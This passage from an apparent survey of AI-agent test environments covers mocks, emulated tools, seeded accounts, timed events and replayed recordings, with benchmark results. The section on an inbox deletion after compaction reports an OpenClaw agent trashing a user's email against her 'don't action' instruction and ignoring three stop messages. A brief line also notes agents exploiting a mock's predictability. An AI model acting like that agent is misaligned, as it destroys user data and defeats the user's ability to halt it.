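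The researchers first set up real MCP servers with test accounts. Human annotators wrote valid calls for each tool, and the researchers ran these calls and recorded the responses. A language model then altered the valid calls to make them fail. It gave a value the wrong type, left out a required field, set a number outside the permitted range, or combined parameters that were each valid but contradicted one another. The researchers ran the altered calls on the live server as well. A second language model checked whether each failure was a proper error from the tool or an unrelated fault, and only verified calls stayed in the collection.

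A language model then wrote a Python program for each tool, using the tool's specification and the recorded calls. The finished simulator is a mock because ordinary code computes its responses and saves changes to the data.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues took 50 real interactions, half successful and half failed, with the 14 tools of Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. Before each comparison, they reconstructed the data that the real server had held at the time, because a simulator could otherwise fail just for lacking the right user or calendar. They compared Tool-Traverse with a simulator that relied on documentation alone.

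| Simulator | Real successes that it accepted | Real failures that it rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Tool-Traverse | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so the first simulator was barely informative. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to constraints it had made up. This kind of error is damaging because the agent does the right thing but gets a response indicating that it didn't.

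A 94% agreement rate is much better, but errors can still add up over a long task. If errors were independent and as common in ordinary use as in the test, an agent making ten calls would get at least one wrong success or failure in about 46% of trials. A response can also match the real service on success or failure and still have the wrong content. On TF-IDF, a measure of text similarity where 1 is a perfect match, Tool-Traverse's responses scored 0.74 and the documentation-only simulator's scored 0.21.

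The comparison covers only one of the benchmark's 12 personal MCP servers, and its 50 interactions are spread over 14 tools, an average of fewer than four per tool. The result would also be weaker if any of the 50 came from the recordings used to write the simulator.

The experiment doesn't refute Pysklo and colleagues. The four products they replicated have unusually thorough public documentation, and they tested the replicas against the real APIs. But the 65 quirks in ClawsBench come from some of the best-documented APIs, which suggests that documentation is a good start but comparison with the real service is still necessary.

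*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its software converts real MCP servers into Python functions and revises the functions until they pass tests. This is meant to avoid the work of writing mocks by hand and the unreliability of having a language model invent each response.

### Emulated services

Tool-Traverse uses language models to write a program before the test begins, whereas an emulated service uses a language model to write every response during the test. The model receives the tool's specification, the agent's call and some description of the current state, and writes what the service might return.

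*SynthTools* (2025) divides this work into two steps. The model first checks the call's parameters, including whether they are consistent with one another and with the state of the task, and returns an error if the call is invalid. Otherwise, it writes a response from the task's data. When the data has nothing relevant, it makes up something realistic, such as a phone number for a colleague.

The emulator then has to find this number in the history and return it again next time. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises a related problem for training, in which a model attempts the same task many times. The same call in the same state can get a different response in each attempt, so one attempt may succeed and another fail for reasons unrelated to what the model did.

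The proposed remedy is to keep earlier calls and responses in the emulator's prompt. With 16 attempts of about ten calls each, there are at most about 160, few enough to include in full. This works well for facts that don't change. But if the agent lists its calendar, adds a meeting and lists the calendar again, an emulator that reuses the first response will leave out the new meeting.

*EnvSimBench* measures how well language models predict the effects of a tool call, using 400 cases from 167 simulated environments. In each case, the model receives the complete current state, the agent's call and the tool's code, then predicts the response and the changes to the state. The correct answer comes from running the code. This task is easier than most emulation, because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the state from a long history.

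In May 2026, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always correctly identified calls that should change nothing, but did much worse on calls that should change something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the correct new state in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve.

With one or two changes, 80% of the model's responses matched exactly, but in at least 58% of cases the model gave the right response and the wrong new state. An agent would see nothing unusual until it read the data again or a grader inspected it.

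These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A prediction counts as correct only if the entire state matches, and the state can depend on information the model lacks, such as the exact time. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. Still, ordinary code makes these changes correctly every time, so an emulator is hard to justify for tasks that depend on a long series of writes.

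*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports older figures for ToolEmu that measure something different. Even the safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time, and 68.8% of the failures identified were valid real-world risks. Nearly a third of the apparent failures were therefore not valid, which is tolerable if the goal is to find risks that people will then examine, but too many for a precise estimate of how often an agent causes harm.

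Companies still use emulation because it covers many tools cheaply. For *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) needed 281 tools from the systems of Dialpad, a business communications company. Testing on the live tools would have risked changing customers' data, and many had no separate test environment. The researchers had a language model write the tools' responses, and added input checks, adjustable failures, a conversation history and a cache of earlier responses.

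This made grading harder. Their rule-based checker looks at whether the agent called the required tools and finished the conversation, and GPT-5.4 passed it in 90.6% of 500 scenarios. Five language models that also judged the transcripts passed GPT-5.4 in 33.8% to 58.6% of scenarios, depending on the judge. The judges also considered manners and company policy, so emulation doesn't explain the whole gap. But a mock with a database would have let the checker confirm that the agent had made the right changes.

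### Are mocks good enough? The ClawEnvKit argument

In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit case that mocks are a sufficient substitute for real services. Their software generates test tasks from a written description and can generate new mock services. They used it to create Auto-ClawEval, a benchmark of 1,040 tasks for assistants such as OpenClaw, at a cost of about $80.

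They argue mainly that the interface determines which skills an agent needs. To send an email, an agent has to choose the right tool, fill in the parameters and recover from errors. If a mock has the same endpoints, parameters and responses as Gmail, then an agent that sends an email correctly on the mock shows the skills it would need on Gmail.

This is reasonable if the mock and real interfaces are the same, but ClawEnvKit's are not. Its instructions for generating a service specify a "simplified" one with four to seven endpoints, all using POST requests. ClawEnvKit gives `POST /gmail/send` as an example of a call that works the same way on the mock and on Gmail, but the real address is longer, and Gmail expects the whole message in an encoded form that an agent can easily get wrong. At most, success on the mock shows that the agent can choose a suitable action and supply the right information.

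Li, Li and colleagues also looked for correct work that their graders had marked as wrong. They read all 52 runs in which the agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. The agent had used a wrong parameter name in 43 of them, hadn't retried after an injected error in five, and had made some other mistake in four. They found no run in which the agent had solved the task in a valid but unexpected way, and concluded that grading errors are not a source of noise in the benchmark.

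The analysis is useful but supports a narrower conclusion. Finding none in 52 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, even if those runs were a random sample of such cases. The researchers also didn't examine low-scoring runs with fewer than ten calls, where an efficient but unexpected solution would be most likely to appear.

All 52 runs took place on the mock, and nobody repeated them on a live service, so the analysis can't show whether the same agents would have failed there. In the 43 runs with wrong parameter names, for example, the agents had received the mock's tool definitions and were at fault for not following them. But some may have used a name that the real service accepts, and would have succeeded there.

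A study of failures also cannot reveal successes that the mock made too easy. An agent might score highly because the mock never requires it to log in again, splits a long list across pages or changes its format. Finding such cases would require repeating the tasks from high-scoring runs on real accounts. Li, Li and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that an agent with a high score "may still fail on real services" if it has learned to exploit the mock's predictability.

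They also argue that the mocks introduce no systematic bias because scores on the full benchmark and on a 104-task version differ by less than 2%. But they report that MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full benchmark and 51.4 on the smaller one. Even identical scores wouldn't rule out bias, because both versions use the same mocks.

### Injected errors

ClawEnvKit makes its mocks less predictable by interfering with 25% of the agent's calls at random. Of these, 35% return a "too many requests" error (429), 35% return a general server error (500), and 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. The agent therefore receives an artificial error on about 17.5% of its calls.

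A fifth of the score, before any safety penalty, depends on recovery. The grader counts an error as recovered if the agent successfully repeats the action within the next five logged calls. In the June 2026 version of the paper, every model and every harness scored 100.0 on this measure, so it can't distinguish between them. Five runs failed because the agent didn't retry, which makes it hard to attribute the perfect scores to recovery being easy for these agents.

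Random errors also reward the wrong response to a rate limit. On a real service, a 429 usually means the agent should slow down, and an immediate retry is likely to fail again. ClawEnvKit returns the error at random, regardless of how fast the agent sends requests, so an immediate retry avoids another error 82.5% of the time. A more faithful mock would count recent requests and refuse new ones until enough time had passed.

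Simulated server errors have a similar problem. A real service may send an email and then fail before confirming it, so an agent that retries without checking sends the email twice. ClawEnvKit adds its errors in a layer outside the service's own code. If that layer blocks the request before the service acts on it, as seems likely, retrying is always safe on the mock, and the test doesn't reward an agent for checking the sent folder first.

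## The contents of the test account and events during a task

A test's difficulty depends partly on what the account contains besides what the task requires, and on whether anything changes while the agent works. Even a perfect copy of Gmail would be an easy test if its inbox held only ten messages, all relevant to the task.

### Filling the account

Testers can write the records by hand, generate them with a language model, or take real records and remove identifying information. To imitate company email without releasing private messages, Singh and colleagues took recurring business themes from the Enron collection, a public archive of the energy company's emails, and generated 65 new messages for EmailBench. They then added 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items, and linked the records so that senders also appear as contacts and meeting attendees, and projects discussed by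 email have matching tasks and meetings.

Many tasks depend on links between emails, contacts and calendar entries. To invite everyone on an email thread to a meeting, an agent has to read the thread, find the senders' details and check the calendar. In results from September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.7% of tasks that involved one area, such as messages or calendar, and 16.7% of those that involved three. The two groups also differ in the kinds of task and in whether the agent had the tools it needed, so the number of areas may not fully explain the gap.

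For MCP-Persona, Wang and colleagues built a "context tree" for each app. In Lark, for example, the user is at the root, with calendars below and events under each calendar. Human annotators worked out each hierarchy from the recorded tool calls. A record that refers to another elsewhere in the tree stores that record's identifier instead of a copy, so if someone's name changes, every chat they belong to can show the new name.

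A language model then assigns one of four methods to each field:

| Method | Source of the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate | A fixed list | A post's location: Beijing or Shanghai |
| Free-form | A language model | The name of a chat channel |
| Random | A small generator program | A chat's long identifier |
| Authentic | Real text with user details masked | A post asking how handwritten English looks to a native speaker |

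Finally, the software links records by sampling from those it has already generated, for instance to choose the members of a chat. Every identifier then refers to an existing record, but the links may not make sense. A chat about a product launch could include someone who has no part in the launch.

Real text keeps the untidy way people write, but if masking software doesn't replace a name the same way everywhere, the agent can't connect that person's emails with their meetings. Models may also have seen public posts in training. Generated text mostly avoids these problems, though an agent may be able to tell from placeholder names that it is in a test.

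Generating a large account without contradictions is difficult. For *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) created ten accounts for a simulated phone with 12 apps. Each account has 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of content, excluding files. A language model first wrote the contacts from short character descriptions, and one contact became the phone's owner. The model then used the contacts to write emails and chats, and wrote the calendar a week at a time, using a summary of the previous week. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that contradictions remain possible. Someone may send messages while the calendar shows them as busy, two people may be close in one app and distant in another, and a chat may mention a photo that isn't in the files.

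*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds noisy data and conflicts between sources for the agent to reconcile. The agent can't distinguish these from accidental errors in the generated data. If it stops to ask about an accidental contradiction, a grader may fail it even though asking was sensible. Testers therefore need a list of the intended conflicts and a way to search for unintended ones.

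Liang and colleagues also object to how some benchmarks store their records. PinchBench keeps its inboxes as text files, so an agent can do email tasks by reading and editing files and never encounter a permission error. STAGE-Claw puts the records into real email, calendar, notes and reminder apps. Across 11 models in June 2026, 95.4% of unsuccessful runs included a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of the tools. This only partly supports the objection, because an agent that forgets to create an event would also fail with text files. Realistic tasks were also expensive to build. Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours, and the benchmark has only 40.

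### Finding the right record

Pysklo and colleagues classify the Agent-Diff tasks along five dimensions:

- the smallest number of API calls that would complete the task (between 1 and 24, with an average of 5.3)
- the operations it needs, such as searching, creating or deleting
- whether it involves one type of record or several
- whether the prompt supplies the necessary identifiers
- how ambiguous the prompt is

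The prompt supplies the identifiers in 77 tasks, and the agent has to find them in the other 147. A task that gives a Slack channel's identifier mainly tests whether the agent can post a message, while one that only describes the channel also tests whether the agent can search for it and choose correctly. One calendar task asks the agent to give "Yuki" write access to a new calendar, which has a single right answer only if the account contains exactly one plausible Yuki.

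Agents have to find identifiers in 42 of the 48 Box tasks but only 23 of the 59 Slack tasks, so a lower score on Box wouldn't show that its API is harder to use.

Human reviewers made some tasks more ambiguous by removing identifiers or by adding typing variations or distractors, which are records the agent could mistake for the right one. In a Box task with a hand-written seed state, the account holds two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, and the agent has to delete the misfiled one. An agent that deletes the first search result without checking its folder will pass only if the misfiled copy comes first.

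Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Agent-Diff prompts, the expected results and some of the seed states. When one model writes all three, it may repeat the same misunderstanding in each, and the task will still look consistent. Pysklo and colleagues had reviewers check that each task could run and that the agent could find the identifiers it needed.

### Why size matters

An agent can read all 65 EmailBench messages, but real archives can be far larger. Slides from UT Austin describe one with 319,000 messages, indexed so that an AI agent can search it. Listing those messages at 100 per page would take 3,190 requests.

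The agent has to search an archive of that size, and the search can fail in ways that don't show up in a small inbox. A common word may return hundreds of results, or the important message may not contain the word the agent searched for. Services also split long lists into pages, and an agent may mistake the first page for the whole list. If an agent that makes this mistake is asked to archive every newsletter, it would archive all of them in a small account but only a fraction in a large one.

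Long outputs also fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Gaia2's accounts are roughly three to six times as large as a 128,000-token window, the minimum for the models that Froger and colleagues tested. If an agent exceeds its window, Gaia2 ends the run and counts it as a failure.

Harnesses for everyday use often shorten the history instead, through compaction, in which a language model summarises the earlier steps and the summary replaces them. If those steps include an instruction from the user and the summary omits it, the agent continues without it.

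### An inbox deletion after compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had been rapidly deleting her inbox (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox". She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

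According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Yue had tried the workflow safely in the test inbox for weeks. She called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Her screenshot shows the agent searching the inbox with a limit of 20 results, then writing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued, so she ran to the computer to intervene. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot target only older mail, so it is unclear how much was lost.

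The cause is also uncertain. Yue herself attributes it to compaction. She had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The harness may not have passed them on while the agent was busy.

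If Yue's explanation is right, weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one, because the small inbox didn't trigger the history compaction that caused the failure. A benchmark could test for this by giving the agent the restriction first, making it read enough to trigger compaction, and only then giving it a reason to delete something. The inbox wouldn't need to be huge, because the tester could lower the threshold at which the harness compacts.

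### Months of activity in Claw-Anything

*Claw-Anything* tests agents with access to much more of a user's digital life. Its tasks come with an average of 191,700 words of context, made up of 108,000 words of stored records and 83,700 words of logs covering more than three months of activity. Tasks in Claw-Eval, another benchmark for personal assistants, average 5,300 words of context. A Claw-Anything task involves 10.1 services on average, compared with 1.3 in Claw-Eval. Of the 200 Claw-Anything tasks, 150 use only the command line, and 50 also involve a phone with a graphical interface.

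The generator starts from a short description of a user and builds the account in rounds. In each round, it picks a template for a task or a noise event. A language model adapts the template to the existing account, then adds new records, log entries and details about the user. Over many rounds, the account accumulates irrelevant and contradictory material.

The generator saves a snapshot at selected rounds, and the model uses it to write a request, a grading program and a reference solution. Automatic filters remove faulty tasks. A strong agent then receives the reference solution and tries to carry it out, and people review the result. In the tasks without an explicit request, the agent has to check the account periodically and recommend something useful.

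In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 34.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 31.8%. With three attempts per task, Opus succeeded at least once on 48.0% of tasks but all three times on only 13.5%. These rates are lower than on earlier benchmarks, but the tasks differ in more than the amount of material. They also involve more services, vaguer requests and unprompted action. Running the same tasks with and without the filler would isolate the effect of size.

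A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 9.8% to 33.5% after training on 1,500 successful runs in accounts that the same generator created for different users. The model may have learned to handle large accounts in general, or only patterns specific to this generator and its graders. A similar gain on accounts from an unrelated generator would support the first explanation.

### Clocks and changes between workdays

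A request to move tomorrow's meeting makes sense only if the agent and the account use the same date. If the seed state is set in March and the agent's computer shows December, tomorrow's calendar will probably be empty. Testers therefore need to choose a date for the account and make sure the agent sees the same one. EmailBench, for example, sets its messages around one fixed reference time.

A fixed clock makes a test easier to repeat, but an agent in a real office has to notice when colleagues change something it has already read, such as the on-call rota.

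*ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks that each last two to six simulated workdays. The agent works with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet, and receives a new message at the start of each day. Between days, the benchmark's software changes the workspace. It notifies the agent of slightly more than half of the changes and makes the rest silently. In one task about a fire-insurance claim, for instance, it silently overwrites a table of rates, and the agent can only detect the change by reading the table again.

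Tests that spread the work over days can also check whether an agent waits. In a car-insurance task, the claimant presses for quick approval on Thursday, but the technical report arrives only on Friday. Kimi K2.5 approved the claim on Thursday. If the workspace never changed, the report would either be there from the start or never arrive, and the test couldn't distinguish an agent that was waiting for the report from one that had simply failed to act.

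In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict success rate, passing every check on 20.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 14.0%, although it had the highest weighted score, which gives credit for partial work (75.8 out of 100, against 74.6 for Opus). Tasks have 15.4 checks on average, so an agent can complete nearly all of a task and still fail the strict measure because it missed one update.

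On the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day than on the first. Opus, for example, fell from 80.6 to 69.0. Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to the outside changes that begin on the second day, but that day also brings different work and different checks. Running the same tasks without the outside changes would show whether those changes caused the drop.

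The results by type of check support their explanation more directly. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they noticed a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. However, they also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they saved their work to the right service, so changes by other people are only part of the difficulty.

*Claw-Anything* puts the context of a ClawMark task at about 2,000 words. This probably understates how much the agent has to take in, because much of the evidence is in scanned documents, photos, audio and video, without transcripts.

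ClawMark's scheduled changes are easy to repeat because they happen between days, while the agent is idle, so slow and fast agents see the same changes at the same point. Before accepting a task, Meng and colleagues ran the task's checks twice on the same frozen workspace and required identical results, including the messages the checks produced.

This makes the grading repeatable, but the agents' scores still vary between runs. Over three full runs, GPT-5.4's weighted score ranged from 72.0 to 73.0 and Kimi K2.6's from 68.4 to 71.2. Sonnet's 1.2-point lead over Opus comes from one run each, so it is not reliable. Applying changes only overnight also leaves out cases where a colleague edits a document while the agent is working on it.

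### Events while the agent is working

In Gaia2, events can change the simulated phone at any moment, including while the model is still writing its next command. The benchmark runs on a platform introduced in *ARE* (2025) and has 1,120 scenarios, of which 800 are original and 320 are variants that add noise or replace some apps with other agents.

In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent sends the mother a chat message, but she replies by email. The agent has to notice the email, stop searching the chat and forward the password.

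Scenario writers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for a set delay after another event. They arrange the events in a dependency graph, which specifies what must happen before each one. For instance, the mother's reply can wait until the agent has asked for the password. Some events also depend on the state of the phone, so a ride cancellation occurs only if the agent has booked a ride. Without these rules, a scheduled message could refer to something the agent never did.

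Given the same starting state and random seed, the environment is deterministic, so the same actions at the same times produce the same results. But an agent's actions and speed vary between runs. A reply due after three minutes may reach one agent in the middle of a search and another after it has finished. Froger and colleagues therefore ran each scenario three times. To keep server outages and rate limits from distorting the timing, the platform pauses the clock while the model responds, then moves it forward by a matching amount. When an agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes.

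The tester also decides which events the agent is notified of. By default, Gaia2 notifies the agent of new emails and messages and of calendar changes made by other attendees. At the lowest setting, the agent is notified only of messages from the user and has to check the apps for anything else. Depending on the setting, a cancelled meeting can therefore test whether the agent responds to a notification or whether it checks for changes on its own.

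GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the scenarios with deadlines. In one of these, the agent must message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and order it if nobody replies within three minutes. When Froger and colleagues removed the time that models spend generating text, GPT-5's score on these scenarios rose to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The default score is more relevant to users who need tasks done on time, but it partly measures server speed during the test. The score without delays is a better measure of whether the model chooses the right actions and times.

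Conference slides on *Gaia2* describe its Execution and Search categories as almost saturated, although GPT-5 still failed about 31% of Execution scenarios and 20% of Search scenarios. As of June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was from September 2025, so the leaderboard can't show whether later models are fast enough to meet the deadlines.

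## Replayed backends: answering the agent from recordings

A tester builds a replayed backend by running an agent on the real service, saving each call with its response, and returning the saved responses to later agents. The tester doesn't have to program a copy of the service, and every agent reads the same real content.

Live content changes fast enough to affect test scores. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) repeated 246 recorded runs on live MCP servers, and only 33% of the 938 completed calls reproduced the recorded result. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different. The share of calls that reproduced the recorded result was 90% for developer tools and 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources, so a score from live servers would depend on the date of the test and the topic of the task.

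### Recording and matching calls

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, describe a typical design. Their benchmark, TAE-Bench, released in November 2026, has 191 tasks that involve documents, spreadsheets, images and other files. Its network software has a live mode, a record mode and a replay mode. The last two work roughly like this:

```
key = (tool, provider, request)
if key is in the recordings: return the stored response
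if mode is "replay": return REPLAY_MISS
response = send the request to the real service
store the response under key
return response
```

In replay mode, the agent can therefore get only stored responses or an error.

Only two of TAE-Bench's 27 tools go online. One fetches web pages, the other searches for places, and both are read-only. When the agent edits a spreadsheet, it changes a real file in its container. The recordings therefore cover only outside information that the agent can't alter, which is the kind of information recordings handle best.

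Even for reads, a second agent often phrases a request slightly differently. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, filled its collection by extensive crawling before the test but still found misses unavoidable, because small variations in an argument, such as a city's name, produce a different key.

### What to return on a miss

The simplest way to handle a miss is to return an error, as Kamiński and colleagues do. The backend can also return the nearest recording or have a language model write a response. *StableToolBench* (2024), an early benchmark, combined recordings with a model. It looked for a stored response under the API's category, tool, name and arguments. If it found none, it used the real API or a model given examples of real calls.

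*GroupTravelBench* retrieves the eight most similar recordings and has a model write a response in the same style. It logs these responses separately and never adds them to the main collection, so that an invented hotel price isn't later mistaken for a recorded one. The researchers can also use the log to see which real calls to make when they next update the recordings.

*Firefly* combines all three responses. Its first stage handles identical calls, and in the second a language model handles similar ones. If a new call means the same as a recorded one, for instance if they differ only in the plural form of a search term, the model can return the stored output unchanged. If a minor detail differs, such as the requested file format, it writes a new response based on the stored ones. If the meaning differs, it returns an error.

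The table shows the outcomes of 124,765 calls by a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and during training.

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call found, stored output returned | 33.1% |
| Model judged a stored call equivalent, stored output returned | 18.4% |
| Model wrote a new response | 13.8% |
| Model rejected the call, error returned | 34.7% |

According to *Firefly*, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real API outputs, but this figure excludes errors. Only 51.5% of all calls received real content (the sum of the first two rows), which is 78.9% of the 65.3% that got a response other than an error.

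How serious the errors are depends on how many of the rejected calls were sensible. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the recorded ones. In successful runs, 75.8% matched the reference solution exactly, and about 24% deviated from it without preventing success. *Firefly* concludes that the errors fall mostly on wrong calls. But an agent that took a valid, unrecorded route would also get errors and probably fail, and its calls would count toward the 66.8%. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live servers would distinguish wrong calls from valid ones that were never recorded.

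*Firefly* also avoided services like email from the start. It considered about 3,000 MCP servers, of which roughly 900 offered any tools, and kept 240. A server had to work without a login and keep no memory between calls, and a personal mailbox meets neither condition.

### A meeting at a different time

Suppose an agent has to find a free hour on 10 March and book a budget review. In the recorded run, the agent lists the day's events, books 10:00 and lists them again to check. A new agent chooses 11:00, which is also free.

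| Step | Recorded run | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists 10 March; the response shows a stand-up at 09:00 | Sends the same request, which matches |
| 2 | Creates the review at 10:00; the service confirms | Creates the review at 11:00, which matches nothing |
| 3 | Lists 10 March; the response shows the stand-up and the review at 10:00 | Sends the same request, which matches, but no stored list has a review at 11:00 |

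An agent might ask for 11:00 at step 2 when the recorded request was for 10:00. If the backend returns an error, the agent can't complete the task, although its choice was as good as the recorded one. If the backend returns the nearest recording, the agent gets a confirmation for 10:00.

A language model can write a convincing confirmation for 11:00, but when the agent checks the calendar in step 3, it gets a stale list. The list either lacks the review or shows one at 10:00 that the agent never booked. The agent may then book the meeting again or report that the booking failed. An agent that never checks avoids this problem, so this backend penalises the more careful agent.

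If the model also wrote the list, it would have to keep track of every change. *EnvSimBench* found that models do this badly even when given the full current state and the tool's code.

The first and third requests are also identical, so they share a key. If the backend stores one response per key, it will return either the later list at step 1, with the review already booked, or the earlier list at step 3, with the review missing. A recorder that checks its stored responses before contacting the service, as TAE-Bench's does, would never capture the later list. Reusing the first response is harmless for web pages, but it gives the wrong answer for a calendar that has changed between requests.

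*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses a different key, made of the call's name and its position among calls with that name. It would return the first stored list for the first list request and the second for the second. This separates the two lists, but the new agent would still see a review at 10:00. Chawla and Koul say that replay is faithful only if a call's output depends on its recorded input alone, and they name databases and clocks as exceptions. Email and calendar services are databases, so they don't meet this condition.

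Reads are easier to replay than writes because a recording stores the request and its output, but not the service's state. While agents only read, the state stays the same, so each request has one correct output and the table of recordings is enough. After a write, the correct output also depends on what the agent has changed.

The tester could add the earlier writes to the key. The responses would then never be stale, but after booking 11:00 the new agent would get a miss on every later read of the calendar. Recording all the alternatives quickly becomes impractical. With ten free slots and three different meetings to book, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible calendars, and one recorded run ends in one of them.

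A plain recording also has no final state for a grader to inspect. Kamiński and colleagues mainly check whether the agent made suitable calls and whether required values appeared in the responses. These checks show that an agent tried to create a meeting, but not what the calendar would have contained afterwards.

### How recordings change scores

DynamicMCPBench shows that a strict recording can lower agents' scores. In July 2026, Kamiński and colleagues used the benchmark to test 24 models on 750 tasks, counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2%. On these tasks, an agent could reorder independent steps, make extra calls and vary its arguments a little, but it failed if it took a route with no recorded counterpart.

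The grader was meant to be more flexible, and it lists two or more interchangeable tools for 15.5% of the required actions in the full collection. But the recording has results only for tools that the original agent used, so some of this flexibility is lost in replay.

Human annotators reviewed the results of the strongest model that the researchers ran locally and agreed with the grader in 74% of cases. They confirmed about 95% of the passes, so most of the disagreement was over runs that the grader had failed. Possible causes include missing recordings and an incomplete list of interchangeable tools. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds.

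Success fell from 39% on tasks that need one or two tools to 13% on those that need five or more. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of long tasks, which is surely part of the cause. But each extra step also gives the agent another chance to make a call that isn't in the recording, so the true decline may be less steep.

A recording may also favour agents that work like the one that made it. Models from several companies created the DynamicMCPBench tasks, and on average a model gained only 0.5 points on tasks from its own family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the others. It may have followed the recorded routes more closely, or its family may have written tasks that suited it in other ways. Removing these tasks moved it from second place to third and barely changed the rest of the ranking.

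Saved content can also make a task easier. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with the same harness on the live web and on saved copies of web pages. They had collected the pages from the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked them by hand.

| Test and model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
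| Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Research, GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated access, and others returned so many advertisements that they used up the agent's token budget. On the web-search tasks, Qwen3 averaged 126,900 input tokens live and 16,900 offline. Zhu and colleagues warn that the two conditions also differ in which pages the agent can find, so the gap can't be attributed to an unstable web alone.

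A recorded inbox could have the same problem. If the recorded agent opened eight messages and seven were relevant, the recording contains almost none of the clutter that makes a real inbox difficult. An agent that gets an error when it opens an unrecorded message could also infer that the message doesn't matter.

### When another model takes over

Some developers score a new agent without running it. They take the log of an old run, replace one model's output with another's at some step, and assume that the rest of the log still applies. For example, routers send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, and some developers test them on logs because running every combination of models would be much more expensive.

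*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested the assumption on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. In about 900 runs, one model started a task and the experiment branched off 30% or 70% of the way through. Each branch began in a fresh container, where the software reran the earlier commands. Then either the other model took over or, as a control, the same model continued.

Repeating recorded commands differs from returning stored outputs because the commands actually run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this approach for AppWorld. In Gonuguntla's experiment, repeating the commands restored the workspace almost perfectly. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one ended with the recorded success or error code.

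The table shows what share of the original run's remaining logged actions came before the first difference and were therefore still valid.

| Original model and branching point | Other model takes over | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, early | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, late | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, early | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, late | 39.4% | 85.8% |

When a new model took over early in a recorded run, only 3–8% of the later recorded states stayed valid. In about three-quarters of these cases, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one.

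The measure is strict because it compares the exact text of commands. If two commands list the same folder with different options, they count as different, and everything after them counts as invalid even if the files are identical. The true share of usable states is therefore probably higher than 3–8%, but a backend that requires exact matches would be just as strict.

The last column shows that even the model that made a recording may depart from it. Gonuguntla used temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model produce the same text every time, but the 4B model still departed from its own log in over 90% of branches and the 14B model in about half. The two models ran in different compressed formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how they were served.

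The study tested two small models on coding tasks, and they solved only 0–3% of them, so it provides little evidence on outcomes. The takeover succeeded in three cases, and the log-based method predicted none of them. The method predicted success in two other cases, but the takeover failed in both. The method matched the real outcome in 97–100% of branches, but a rule that always predicted failure would also have matched that often.

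The percentages may differ in office work. There are fewer ways to request Tuesday's calendar than to search a code repository, so more reads might match a recording. Writes would probably match less often, because two models rarely write the same email word for word.

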